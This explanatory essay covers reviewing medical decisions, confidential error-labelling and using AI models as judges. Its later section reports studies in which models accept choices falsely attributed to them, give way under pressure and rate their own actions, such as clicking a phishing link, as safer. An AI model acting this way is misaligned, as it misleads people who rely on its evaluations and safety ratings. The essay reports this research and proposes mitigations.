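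*Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* (Fernainy, Frederickson and Menendez, 2026) recommends nonpunitive settings in which surgeons can admit that they should change course. It also suggests personal logs that include uneventful recoveries as well as complications, peer review of all complex cases, and discussions of good results that ask whether the surgeons were right for the right reasons. The last two would help a hospital label more decisions that turned out well by luck, which ordinary case reviews mostly miss. But the review bases these suggestions on behavioral science and clinical experience, and it reports no trials of them.

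The difficulty is that a hospital sometimes has to act on what a doctor admits. It could keep the labels from anyone who decides on discipline or promotion, and still investigate serious harm through other channels. Patients might reasonably object if a doctor's confidential label were the only record that something had gone wrong.

The lottery study could test this remedy at little extra cost. The researchers would randomly assign some advisers to label anonymously and others to label under their names and lose pay if they admit a violation. If people excused 60% of their violations when admitting one reduced their pay and 45% when it didn't, the penalty would account for 15 points, and the other 45 would be errors that confidentiality can't fix.

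### Whether AI judges help

An AI judge has no stake in the doctor's self-image. It can read thousands of charts cheaply, and the hospital can hide the outcome from it by deleting the last page of each chart. However, Wu cautions against treating AI judges as a simple replacement for people.

Wu gave fifteen models a version of the choice blindness test. Each model chose between two responses, and Wu then calmly attributed the other choice to it. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some of the low rates depended on the model seeing its earlier reasoning. One model's rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when its first answer contained only the choice. The models were also more likely to accept the wrong choice when their preference had been weak. Most of them also gave way under open pressure, so a doctor shouldn't be able to argue with the AI that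 labels her discharge.

AI judges also have a self-assessment bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. The models tended to rate the same action more favorably when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had taken the action made little difference. The bias was generally strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. In an example from an earlier abstract of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that had to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

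If our doctor had consulted an AI system before discharging the man, that system would be a poor choice to label the discharge, at least in the same conversation, because it would partly be judging its own advice. Khullar and colleagues note that presenting the action in a new context easily avoids the failures they found. Using a different model would be a further precaution. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so rates for current models may differ.

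An AI judge can be biased about people even in a fresh conversation. A model that has learned from users' ratings to approve of users' conduct may approve of the doctor's too, and a model that has learned from case reviews may judge discharges by their results. A hospital can test for both biases by including the AI as another outsider in the crossed study, showing it the same records with different endings and comparing its labels with the reference standard. The hospital may also get more reliable answers if it asks the AI whether the patient explains his risk in the recording, and lets the doctor who stated the value decide what counts as an informed wish.
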